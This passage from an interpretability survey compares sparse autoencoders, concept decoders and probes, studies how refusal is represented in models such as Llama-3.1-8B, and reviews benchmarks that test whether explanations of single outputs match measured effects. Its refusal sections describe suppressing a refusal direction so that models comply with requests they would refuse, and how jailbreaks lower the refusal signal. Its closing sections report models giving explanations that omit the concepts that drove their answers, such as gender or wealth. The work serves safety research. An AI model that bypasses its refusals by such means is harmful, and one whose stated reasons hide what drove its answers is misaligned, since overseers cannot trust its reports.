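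ClassifSAE's advantage in similarity holds on every model and is largest on the biggest ones, but it has little to do with learning from behaviour. Le Bail and colleagues switched their two additions on and off separately. The classifier increased the concepts' effect on the output, while the penalty on features that fire too often made the concepts more coherent. The penalty doesn't use the model's labels, so anyone training an ordinary SAE could use it.

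Because the tasks are real, nobody knows the true concepts behind the labels. The experiment can show that one set of concepts has more effect or is more coherent, but not that either set matches the true concepts.

### Concept decoders and SAEs on the same web text

Huang and colleagues trained SAEs on the same passages as their Predictive Concept Decoder (PCD), whose encoder learns by helping a second network predict upcoming text, and compared the SAEs' features with the PCD's concepts. They measured how well a written description of a feature predicted its activations, averaged over 400 random features. They also measured coverage. For each user attribute, such as marital status, they found the single feature that best separated two values, such as "married" and "divorced", and recorded its accuracy on held-out prompts. This resembles the ceiling rule for LlamaScope, which uses the true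 labels to choose the feature.

With fewer than 36 million tokens of training text, the PCD with 16 active concepts per token did better than SAEs with 16 or 50 active features. With more text, the SAEs with 50 active features overtook it, largely because the PCD stopped improving. Allowing the PCD more active concepts didn't help in preliminary experiments. SAEs trained to match the model's output probabilities also levelled off, and their coverage even got worse as the training text grew.

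Training on prediction therefore seems efficient when text is scarce but limited when it is plentiful. The longest runs used only 144 million tokens, whereas public dictionaries typically use billions. Extrapolating the curves would favour the ordinary SAEs, although Huang and colleagues didn't test that far.

Another of their experiments favours the PCD. They froze their best SAE and trained the decoder with it in place of the PCD's own encoder. The resulting system did poorly on the questions about users' gender and age on which the normal PCD had roughly matched LatentQA. So features with better descriptions can be less useful for predicting what the model assumes about people. Part of the difference may be that a decoder works best with an encoder that has adapted to it.

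### When the researcher already has the labels

Two widely cited studies from 2025 compare SAEs with methods that receive labelled examples of each concept. AxBench, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tests whether a method can detect a concept in a text and whether it can steer a model towards the concept. It found that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. For detection, a good baseline was the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method that changed the activations.

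By contrast, the SAE had seemed to do better in the case studies of Templeton and colleagues, but those used only a few examples of each concept, so its advantage may depend on labelled examples being scarce.

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for an advantage in such difficult conditions by training probes on SAE features and on the original activations when examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test data differed from the training data. The SAE probes performed better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes did not consistently improve performance.

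These results are evidence against using dictionary features to detect concepts that a researcher can already name and label. They don't show that training on behaviour is better, because the methods that did best were trained on concept labels, which behaviour-trained methods don't use. Detecting a concept accurately also doesn't show that it causes an output.

The choice between probes and dictionaries may matter less in some simple cases than these comparisons suggest. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used sentences of one fixed form, such as "the actor will see the chef". They assigned a vector to each word and each grammatical role, combined the vectors by a fixed rule, and fitted the result to the activations of several models. The fitted vectors accounted for more than 60 percent of the variance in the activations of large language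 models. Zhang and McCoy then used these vectors to construct linear probes and SAEs, which performed comparably to the usual trained versions. But they knew every concept in the sentences beforehand, whereas the income example is difficult because nobody knows the concepts in advance.

### Influential features that match no known concept

Suppose Llama's activations distinguished obviously invented biographies from the others, but this had no effect on its answers. A general dictionary might have a feature for this distinction, but an encoder trained on the four income classes would discard it, and an auditor using that encoder would never learn of it.

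*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) provides an example with measurements, although not from a language model. PolarBERT is a transformer trained on data from IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice that records flashes of light caused by neutrinos. It compresses each event into 256 numbers, and its final component, the direction head, uses them to estimate where the neutrino came from. Physicists can calculate properties of each event directly, such as its brightness or how much of the signal is probably noise, so they can check a feature's label against measurements.

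The researchers first trained an ordinary SAE with 1,024 features. Of the features that could be named, the clearest responded to bright events with little noise. It was higher for a bright, low-noise event than for a dim, noisy one 91 percent of the time, but the direction head hardly used it. Removing it changed the average error in direction by 0.03 degrees, about the same as removing unrelated features, while replacing all 256 numbers with their averages changed the predicted direction by 56 degrees. Removing all 194 features that faded as noise increased also had no effect. This last result held in three of the four SAEs trained from different starting points.

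They then trained four dictionaries to preserve the direction head's output. Two had no other goal, and two also had to reconstruct the activations.

| Training goal | Features that affect the direction | Accuracy of the best "bright, low-noise" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Output only, first run | 16 | 0.53 |
| Output only, second run | 11 | 0.53 |
| Output and reconstruction, first run | 6 | 0.87 |
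| Output and reconstruction, second run | 6 | 0.88 |

Accuracy is the same pairwise score as above, so guessing scores 0.5. Training on the output found features that influence the output. But when Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues compared these features with every physical concept they could measure, including the event's energy, depth, shape and direction, no match passed their tests. The dictionaries trained on the output alone also lost the nameable feature. Those trained with both goals recovered it, but the recovered feature had no effect on the direction.

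Features that matched no concept in this study may still be nameable. The researchers tried a limited list of concepts, and the features may be mixtures of several physical quantities, since matching the output doesn't by itself prevent mixing. Estimating direction may also be an unusually bad case, because people have few intermediate concepts for that geometric calculation. By contrast, when a language model refuses a request, "harmful" is at least a plausible intermediate step.

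The ordinary SAE had the same problem. Removing one of its features increased the direction error on bright events by 15 degrees. That feature rose with brightness on average but was nearly useless for telling whether a particular event was bright. Setting it above or below its natural value made the predictions worse, so it seems to keep the activations in a range the direction head can handle rather than represent anything in particular.

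The general dictionary was useful on a second task. The researchers trained another component to predict, from the same 256 numbers, how large the error in direction would be. Removing the "bright, low-noise" feature now raised the predicted error by roughly a third, and the effect appeared with all four SAEs. The feature was therefore a cause of this second behaviour, although it had not affected the first. A dictionary trained only to preserve the direction would not have revealed this.

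The ordinary SAE also had large gaps. A linear probe could predict from the activations how closely an event's light followed a straight line, but the best single SAE feature accounted for only 12 percent of the variation, and it took 128 selected features to do nearly as well as the full set. The SAE also produced candidates nobody had planned to look for, including 207 features that rose or fell steadily with the neutrino's vertical angle. None of these survived the controls. A general dictionary therefore gives an auditor unexpected leads, but most of them may fail when tested.

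Missing features would matter less if auditors could train a new set of concepts for each new behaviour they wanted to study. On one news dataset, Le Bail and colleagues trained ClassifSAE for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in only 14 minutes on a single graphics processor. But the auditor has to know which behaviour to train on. By contrast, the neutrino model's general dictionary contained the "bright, low-noise" feature before the component that relied on it existed.

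## Whether different explanations of refusal agree

Researchers have traced language models' refusals to a single direction in the activations, the harmfulness of the request, its topic, particular sets of weights and a concern about legal liability. Four of the studies below examined versions of Llama-3.1-8B, so differences between models can't account for every disagreement. But a model has to process the request, select a response and generate its first words, and explanations of different steps can all be correct.

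### One direction or many

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction mediates refusal in chat models. Suppressing it made the models comply with requests they would normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety in several languages, describes this result as the basis for many later attacks and defences. It also reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) challenged the result by finding cones of infinitely many directions that can all mediate refusal. The two findings are compatible if the 2024 claim means that one direction is enough to mediate refusal, rather than that only one direction can.

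Neither finding shows what such a direction represents. It could represent the harmfulness of the request, the decision to decline, or just a tendency to begin with "I'm sorry". *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a clear case of the last kind in replies where Qwen3-1.7B declines because it doesn't know the answer. The ten tokens the direction promoted most were all forms of "as", followed by "there", another common opening for these replies. Nobody has tested whether the same direction produces refusals of harmful requests.

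*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) concludes from several controls that, in models that take spoken input, the refusal direction is linked to refusal but not specific to harmfulness. Removing the direction made the first token less likely to begin a refusal, but the share of refusals that became harmful answers ranged from three quarters in one model to none in another. The effect on the first token is therefore a poor measure of the effect on the whole reply.

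### Two coordinates named from a plot

Goyal and colleagues used their encoder for causal differentiating concepts to look for concepts behind refusal. They took harmful prompts from four public collections (MaliciousInstruct, HarmBench, AdvBench and TDC2023), harmless prompts from Alpaca, and pseudo-harmful prompts, which sound dangerous but aren't, from OR-Bench. The three behaviour classes were high, medium and low probability of refusal by Llama-3.1-8B. The encoder did not receive the labels "harmful", "pseudo-harmful" and "harmless".

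Goyal and colleagues had the encoder learn two coordinates and plotted the prompts. Without the contrastive loss, an encoder trained to predict the class separated harmful, pseudo-harmful and harmless prompts, but harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts differed in both coordinates, as did pseudo-harmful and harmless ones. With the contrastive loss, each of these differences lined up with one axis. They interpreted the first coordinate as harmfulness and the second as topic, and they report a similar plot for a Qwen model.

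The names are plausible because a harmful prompt and a pseudo-harmful one can share an alarming topic and differ only in harmfulness, while a pseudo-harmful prompt and a harmless one are both acceptable and differ in topic. But the names are based on looking at the plot, and others would also fit the data. All the pseudo-harmful prompts came from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, so the second coordinate might reflect a difference in writing style or length.

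The plot also doesn't show that refusal depends on two concepts. A single number, the probability of refusal, is enough to sort the prompts into the three classes. The encoder used two coordinates because the researchers chose two and required the learned shifts to span both.

Goyal and colleagues report no intervention on Llama in this case study and leave steering to future work. The plot therefore can't show whether harmfulness caused the refusals or was still encoded in the final layer without causing them.

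### Harmfulness without refusal

Jiachen Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), who are not the developers of HI-Concept, reported interventions on harmfulness in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared the activations of Llama2-Chat-7B, Llama3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole input, which comes slightly later because chat software adds formatting after the request.

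Most examples can't separate harmfulness from refusal, because models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the exceptions, which were harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", which is about a trading strategy. At the end of the request, the activations for these exceptions mostly resembled those for other requests of the same harmfulness, but at the end of the input they resembled those for requests that had received the same response.

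They derived a direction from each position, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. On Llama2, the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made Llama3 refuse up to 94 percent of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100 percent. On Llama2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction, perhaps because harmfulness alone is not always enough to cause refusal.

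Since both directions can produce refusals, the researchers needed a task in which the directions would have different effects. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding a direction that makes a harmless request seem harmful to the model should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding one that only makes refusal wording more likely should leave it at "No". On Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answers, but adding the refusal direction generally didn't. Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests changed the answers from "Certainly" to "No".

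This is much better evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate than a plot is. It is weaker evidence of what the refusal direction is, because "No" is an ordinary answer here, not a refusal, and a direction that promoted negative words of any kind would give the same result.

The harmfulness result was also hard to reproduce on one model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the question task on newer models. Adding a harmfulness direction changed 33 percent of replies from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and, at first, 23 percent from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But in a second test on Llama, which matched the size of the change and included random directions for comparison, the harmfulness direction changed no replies and even pushed towards "safe". So there is little evidence that this direction controls harm judgements in Llama-3.1-8B, the model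 in Goyal and colleagues' plot.

If the two signals are separate, a model can comply with a request while its activations still represent the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in some jailbreaks, which lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too. A detector based on the harmfulness signal recognised 75 percent of the persuasive prompts that had worked on Qwen2, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. But the detector recognised only 53.5 percent of jailbreaks built from prompt templates, while Llama Guard recognised 91.4 percent. The researchers call their work an existence proof, and they tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

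### How much moral information affects refusal

A model may represent much about a request that doesn't affect its decision to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson investigated this with matched pairs of requests that led to opposite moral judgements. He copied activations from one request into the run on the other and measured how far this moved the model along two directions, one for refusing and one for judging the request wrong. He then copied only part of the activations and calculated what share of the original movement remained.

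In the table, the "moral directions" distinguish moral from neutral text, and the "harm direction" is a single direction for harmfulness. A value of 1 would mean that copying this part alone reproduces the full effect.

| Model | Refusal, moral directions copied | Refusal, harm direction copied | Moral judgement, moral directions copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
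| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

On OLMo, the single harm direction affected refusal at least as much as 16 moral directions did. This is possible because most of the harm direction lies outside the moral ones. As the set of copied directions grew from 3 to 16, the effect on moral judgement rose from 0.46 to 0.66, but the effect on refusal stayed at about 0.25. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusals depend on harm and not on most of the moral information it uses for judgements. In Llama, the moral directions affected refusal about as much as they affected judgement. Suppressing refusal also lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgements from 0.75 to 0.60, while OLMo's hardly changed.

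The contrast within OLMo is less certain than it looks in the table. One direct comparison of refusal and judgement, based on 42 pairs, had a confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The measurements also track movement along a refusal direction, not actual refusals, and OLMo refused only about 17 percent of even the most severe requests in a separate test. For Llama, the researcher had some freedom in choosing the layer. For Qwen, the pre-registered test could not distinguish between the two patterns.

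A fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its refusal direction aligned more with harm than with other moral content, but this is only a correlation. When the experimenter started the model's reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused in all seven cases. Arguments could also change its decision from refusing to complying, though less reliably. For a model like this, an explanation based only on the activations at the end of the prompt would be incomplete, because the reasoning that follows can still change the decision.

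### Different weights with the same effect

Some researchers look for refusal in the model's weights instead of its activations. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, audited seven methods for ranking weights by importance. They ranked rows of weight matrices. Each row computes one number in a layer's output, and setting the row to zero removes that number from the computation.

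A common check on such a ranking is whether it stays the same when computed from different amounts of text. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ranking by average activation was very stable, with a correlation of 0.994 between the versions based on 8 and 128 samples. Eswar and colleagues then removed the 30 percent of rows ranked least important by each method and measured the model's perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts text less well. Perplexity was about 140,000 with the average-activation ranking, compared with 98 for integrated gradients and 830 for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), two methods that estimate each row's contribution to the output. LRP did better than average activation even though its ranking was the least stable of those compared. A ranking can be stable and still wrong, so reproducibility alone wouldn't validate the features in an explanation of refusal either.

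The researchers compared harmful prompts with matched harmless ones and looked for rows that favoured compliance more strongly on the harmful prompts. Removing the rows selected by the contribution-based methods raised Llama's refusal rate on hate and crime to between 82 and 95 percent, while its refusal rate on the matched harmless prompts stayed at 8 percent or less. Removing the rows selected by average activation, which gave a stable ranking, instead lowered refusals of hateful prompts from 48.8 to 12.4 percent.

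The choice of rows mattered. Llama refused 93 percent of the crime prompts when the researchers removed the rows chosen by LRP, but an average of 26 percent when they removed the same number of rows from each layer at random. Yet LRP and integrated gradients chose largely different rows. In all four models tested, only 3 to 6 percent of the rows in at least one method's top 1 percent were in both. Since each set was enough to increase refusals, neither can be called the refusal mechanism. Eswar and colleagues say they did not test whether the rows were necessary.

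Their experiment also tests something slightly different from the others. It finds rows whose removal makes a model refuse more, but these may not be the rows that make the unedited model refuse. The edit also raised unwarranted refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, whose prompts sound harmful but aren't, from 30 percent to between 57 and 88 percent. In Goyal and colleagues' terms, the edited model seems to respond to the topic of a request at least as much as to its harmfulness.

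### Refusal across kinds of harm

The studies also disagree on whether refusal is the same for every kind of harm. Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for each risk category, such as physical harm or illegal activities. On Qwen2, the refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.89 to the refusal directions for the other categories. The same comparison for harmfulness directions gave an average of 0.6. They infer that a model represents different kinds of harm but has one fairly general way of refusing.

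Other findings suggest that refusal has separate parts. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, a forum post about experiments on models of roughly 9 billion parameters, reports two almost perpendicular directions that control refusal for two different categories. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) divides the refusal direction of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT into components that align with categories and affect the vocabulary of refusals. In the weight audit, the rows for hate and crime overlapped considerably, as did those for medical and legal requests, but the two groups overlapped little with each other.

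These results conflict less than they seem to. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.89, about 21 percent of each one's squared length is still perpendicular to the other (1 − 0.89²). Refusals could therefore share a large common component and have smaller components for particular categories, which a sparse autoencoder might pick out as separate features. The difference may also lie in the wording, since the forum post describes one of its two directions as mostly related to vocabulary, with only weak detection of the category, and says it can't yet show that the directions reflect different causes. An experimenter could test this by adding the direction for one category to harmless requests on unrelated subjects. If the model then refused in the usual general terms, the direction would be controlling refusal, and if it objected to a harm that the request didn't involve, the direction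 would include the category.

### User safety or legal liability

Huang and colleagues compared what Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes about its refusals with what their Predictive Concept Decoder reports from Llama's activations. Llama refused all 50 harmful prompts and typically gave user safety as the reason. When the researchers asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time.

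They looked for support in the concepts that the decoder receives. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned "legal or formal contexts" and "circumstances of responsibility". They take this as evidence that legal concerns are present in the activations. But they say it's hard to design an experiment that directly tests why a refusal occurred, and they call such uses of the decoder speculative.

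The evidence is weak even for that modest claim. The full description of the concept also mentions tokens like "." and references to future events. A concept that responds to full stops would be active on almost any prompt, and the researchers don't report how often it is active on harmless requests. The concept was also active in nearly every case, but the decoder's answers mentioned liability in only half of them, so the concept can't explain which answers mentioned it. The question itself may have suggested liability, which is an obvious reason for an assistant to be concerned about itself.

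Another difficulty is that the encoder reads layer 15, and Reblitz-Richardson found signs that refusal in Llama-3.1-8B is largely determined by about that depth. In his experiments, copying activations from a harmless request moved the model away from refusal consistently in earlier layers but not at layer 16. A legal concept at layer 15 might therefore reflect the wording of an upcoming refusal, which may describe the request as illegal.

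None of this shows that Llama's own explanation is right. We would expect a model trained to refuse politely to mention user safety, whatever caused the refusal. The decoder and Llama's reply give competing explanations of the same decision, and so far neither has support from an intervention.

### Testing the accounts on one model

Most of the other accounts can describe parts of the same process. The model represents how harmful a request is by the end of the request, later computation turns this and other information into a refusal, and the last layers select an opening such as "I'm sorry". Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction belongs to the first step, and their refusal direction belongs to the second or third. The rows of weights may contribute to any of the three steps.

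Studies disagree about what refusal depends on in Llama-3.1-8B. Goyal and colleagues found that it depends on harmfulness and topic, whereas Reblitz-Richardson found that it depends on a broad range of moral content. This may be partly because Goyal and colleagues' method needs more classes than concepts. With three classes, it could identify at most two concepts, however many Llama uses.

Researchers could first test this using only text, by writing requests that vary harmfulness, alarming topics and illegality separately. Climbing without ropes is dangerous but mostly legal, copying a film without permission is illegal but physically safe, and killing a computer process only sounds alarming. If liability drives refusals, illegality should raise the refusal rate even when nobody could get hurt, whereas if harmfulness drives them, danger should raise it even when the activity is legal. Researchers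 could use the same requests to check whether Goyal and colleagues' second coordinate varies with the topic or with something else, such as the style of a dataset.

A second test would check the proposed order of events inside the model. The experimenter would run the model on a harmless request and a closely matched harmful one, then copy only the harmfulness signal at the last token of the harmful request into the same position in the harmless run. If harmfulness causes refusal, the model should refuse more often than after a random change of the same size. The experimenter would then repeat the test while holding the refusal direction at the end of the input at its original value. If the extra refusals disappeared, harmfulness would be acting through that direction. If they remained, Llama would have another route from harmfulness to refusal. The many cones of directions and the non-overlapping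 sets of rows give some reason to expect such a route.

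## Whether explanations of single outputs match measured effects

Llama usually gave user safety as its reason for refusing a harmful request. To check such a reason for a single output, a researcher needs a second version of the input in which one concept has a different value. Producing this version is the hard part. The change in the model's output between the two versions is the individual causal concept effect, and the researcher can score an explanation by how closely it predicts that change.

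### Restaurant reviews edited by people

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) asked crowdworkers to edit 2,299 reviews from the restaurant site OpenTable, changing one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambience or noise) and leaving the rest alone. For example, a worker could change the lobster from excellent to terrible while keeping the review's praise for the decor and its complaint about the waiter. Five people then labelled the aspects of each text and gave it one to five stars. The collection grew to 15,089 texts. For 99 percent of the edits, a majority of the labellers agreed that the edit had achieved its goal.

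Changing the food from bad to good raised the human rating by 1.84 stars on average and BERT's predicted rating by 1.90. The same change in service raised them by 0.98 and 1.42, so service affected BERT's predictions more than it affected people's ratings.

Abraham and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, with a very simple form of matching. This baseline picks another real review whose aspects match those of the edited review, then subtracts the model's output for the original review from its output for the match. It was the best overall at capturing the direction and size of the effects. Only two other methods equalled the best result on any measure: INLP, which erases a concept from the activations, and S-Learner, a regression that predicts the model's output from the aspect labels.

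The comparison was uneven, though. The baseline and S-Learner received the direction of each change, such as bad to good, along with predicted labels for the other aspects. TCAV and ConceptSHAP received neither, and a method can hardly predict whether a rating will rise without information on whether the food got better or worse.

### Two versions of one nurse

When crowdworkers change one concept in a review, they keep everything else the same, but changing one concept often changes others. LIBERTy, the benchmark Toker and colleagues released in January 2026, calculates those further changes from explicit rules, as with the applicant whose degree depended partly on gender.

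GPT-4o writes both versions of each text. The two versions have the same noise in the rules and the same two background factors, a template and a persona. The template is an outline, such as the structure of a real Reddit post with the details removed. The persona is a set of facts about the author, such as a hobby or a reason for choosing a career.

| Dataset | Text | Outcome to predict | Concepts |
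|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | a nurse's interview with human resources | no, verbal or physical violence | seven, such as gender, age and department |
| Disease detection | a post on a medical forum | migraine, sinusitis or influenza | seven symptoms |
| CV screening | a job applicant's personal statement | regular, good or exceptional candidate | eight, such as race, education and experience |

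In the disease data, the outcome comes first because the illness determines the symptoms. The rules for workplace violence follow a published study of nurses in Minnesota.

Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five models. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a Qwen-2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on each task, while Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o answered from instructions alone.

### Error distance and order-faithfulness

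Each model gives a probability for each of the three outcomes, so an effect consists of three changes in probability. Error distance measures how far the explanation's estimate is from the measured effect, and zero is a perfect score. It is the average of the cosine distance between the two lists of changes, the Euclidean distance between them, and the difference in their lengths as vectors.

Some methods give importance scores in arbitrary units, for which an error distance would mean little. Order-faithfulness checks only whether an explanation ranks two concept changes correctly. If e₁ and e₂ are their measured effects and m₁ and m₂ the estimates, it is the share of outcomes k for which

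sign(e₁ₖ − e₂ₖ) = sign(m₁ₖ − m₂ₖ).

Suppose a model gives an applicant probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for the three outcomes. These probabilities would be 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40 if the applicant had a master's degree, and 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 if the applicant's gender were different.

| | Regular | Good | Exceptional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect of education | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Measured effect of gender | −0.10 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
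| Measured difference | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.25 |
| Estimated effect of education | −0.40 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Estimated effect of gender | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| Estimated difference | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 |

The two differences have the same sign for "regular" and "exceptional" but not for "good", so order-faithfulness is 2/3. The error distances are small, about 0.09 for education and 0.06 for gender. An explanation can therefore estimate each effect fairly well and still be wrong about which concept did more to make the applicant "good".

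### How the methods scored

The table gives error distance followed by order-faithfulness. The first column of scores averages over all models and datasets, except that the erasure method LEACE was applicable only to symptoms and to the three trained models.

| Method | Average | Explaining DeBERTa | Explaining GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text rewritten by a language model | 0.55, 0.49 | 0.50, 0.59 | 0.58, 0.49 |
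| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45, 0.69 | 0.38, 0.76 | 0.53, 0.67 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.78 | 0.52, 0.68 |
| Matching on general sentence representations | 0.49, 0.65 | 0.49, 0.69 | 0.53, 0.67 |
| Matching on an untuned DeBERTa's representations | 0.51, 0.64 | 0.52, 0.68 | 0.59, 0.64 |
| Matching on a fine-tuned DeBERTa's representations | 0.34, 0.74 | 0.16, 0.88 | 0.48, 0.70 |
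| Erasure with LEACE | 0.65, 0.46 | 0.62, 0.42 | – |

The best method finds similar texts using representations from a DeBERTa model fine-tuned to predict the outcome. Toker and colleagues suggest that the model learns during fine-tuning which differences between texts matter for the task, so the nearest neighbours are more relevant. The method still gets about a quarter of the order comparisons wrong.

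This explains the results for DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen better than those for the other two models. The three trained models learned the same outcomes as the matching model, and one of them is also a DeBERTa, so they probably treat similar texts alike. GPT-4o never learned the benchmark's rules, and fine-tuned matching has almost no lead there. For GPT-4o's judgements of CVs, rewriting had the lowest error of any method, at 0.43 compared with 0.50 for fine-tuned matching. An auditor of a commercial model might get better results by fine-tuning the matching model on the commercial model's own answers.

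Rewriting did badly overall, although Gat and colleagues found in 2023 that it beat matching on the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues argue that language models edit short reviews much as crowdworkers do, so they could score well on the earlier test by imitating people. In the new benchmark, changing an applicant's gender can also change their degree, and a light edit won't make that second change.

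Despite its lower score, rewriting suits an auditor who wants the effect of gender with the degree held fixed, because the edit is light. The rewrites came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, while the reference texts and the texts available for matching came from GPT-4o, so any reaction to Gemini's style would count as an error only for rewriting. The choice of instructions may also have lowered rewriting's score slightly. The researchers call the instruction that lists mediators the best of the four they tried, but another did slightly better on CVs in their own results.

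### GPT-4o and demographic concepts

The pairs of texts can also be used to measure directly what a model responds to. Toker and colleagues define sensitivity as the sum of the absolute changes in the three probabilities, averaged over texts and changes to a concept. The last column shows the same measure for the benchmark's own rules.

| Concept changed | GPT-4o | Benchmark's rules |
|---|---|---|
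| Nurse's gender | 0.59 | 1.27 |
| Nurse's age | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| Nurse's race | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Nurse's department | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| Applicant's gender | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Applicant's age | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Applicant's race | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Applicant's work experience | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Applicant's certificates | 0.23 | 0.60 |

GPT-4o responds strongly to a nurse's department and an applicant's experience but much less to gender and age. The researchers attribute this to training that discourages models from using demographic information. That may be right, but a nurse's race affected GPT-4o more than the rules specified, and the model responded about as weakly to professional certificates as to an applicant's gender. Llama-3.1-8B had sensitivities of 0.21 to 0.23 for all seven concepts in the nurse interviews, including department, so it can't have been reacting to demographics in particular.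 Neither model learned the rules, so there is no reason to expect either model to match the last column. Comparing the same model before and after the relevant training would test the explanation better.

### The cost of synthetic text

Because language models wrote all the texts, the benchmark may favour methods that work on unusually regular writing. Matching depends on finding similar texts, which is easy among hundreds of personal statements generated from the same eight concepts. Real CVs differ in many more ways, and the CV of an applicant with an unusual career may have no close match.

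Toker and colleagues reply that the rules don't have to describe the world, because an explanation only has to be faithful to the model it explains. If a model relies on an artificial pattern, a good method should report that. This is a good defence of the measured effects, but it doesn't settle whether the methods would rank the same on real texts. Human readers gave the writing an average of 4.85 out of 5 for fluency, and rated the pairs 4.44 for how plausibly the same person could have written both. CVs had the lowest plausibility score, 4.07.

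The wording can also change when the background factors are held fixed. In one published pair, the original text describes a male nurse named James, whom the interviewer greets by name. When the researchers changed the nurse's gender, the rules also moved the nurse to another department, and GPT-4o left out the name. If a model reacts to the missing name, the benchmark counts its reaction as an effect of gender. GPT-4o wrote the texts and is also one of the models under study, and its reactions to its own writing may not be typical.

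### The reasons a model gives

A model's explanation of its answer rarely includes a number to compare with a measured effect, but it does mention some concepts and leave out others. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares how often a model mentions each concept with how much that concept affects its answers. In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman in 74 percent of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

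They define two quantities for each concept C in a question x. The causal effect is the KL divergence between the model's answers after and before a change, averaged over the alternative values c′:

CE(x, C) = average of KL(P(answer | x with C = c′), P(answer | x)).

The explanation-implied effect, EE(x, C), is the probability that the model's explanation presents C as an influence, averaged over the original question and the changed versions. Causal concept faithfulness is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in the question. It is 1 if the model mentions concepts in proportion to their effects, and negative if it mostly mentions those with the smallest effects.

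GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, proposed other values, sorted the concepts into categories and wrote the edited questions. Matton and colleagues then collected 50 replies to each version from the model under study. Fifty replies give only a rough estimate of the probabilities, so they fitted one statistical model to the whole dataset, assuming that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size. If gender matters in many of the questions, for example, its estimated effect in any one question moves towards its effect in the others. They pooled the correlations in a similar way.

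The researchers used 30 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 30 from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. The table gives average faithfulness, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

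The oldest model scores highest on both tasks, but the intervals are too wide to rank the three.

### A bake sale and an emergency

One BBQ question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a library bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model must say who is generally incompetent or that this can't be determined.

| Concept | GPT-3.5, effect | GPT-3.5, mentioned | GPT-4o, effect | GPT-4o, mentioned |
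|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o always mentioned a concept that hardly mattered and never mentioned the one that mattered most. The correlation for these three pairs of numbers is −0.5, and pooling changes it to −0.34. GPT-3.5 gets a high score of 0.72, even though it almost never mentioned wealth, which had a large effect on its answers. A good correlation can therefore hide the omissions an auditor is looking for, so the table for a question is more useful than its score.

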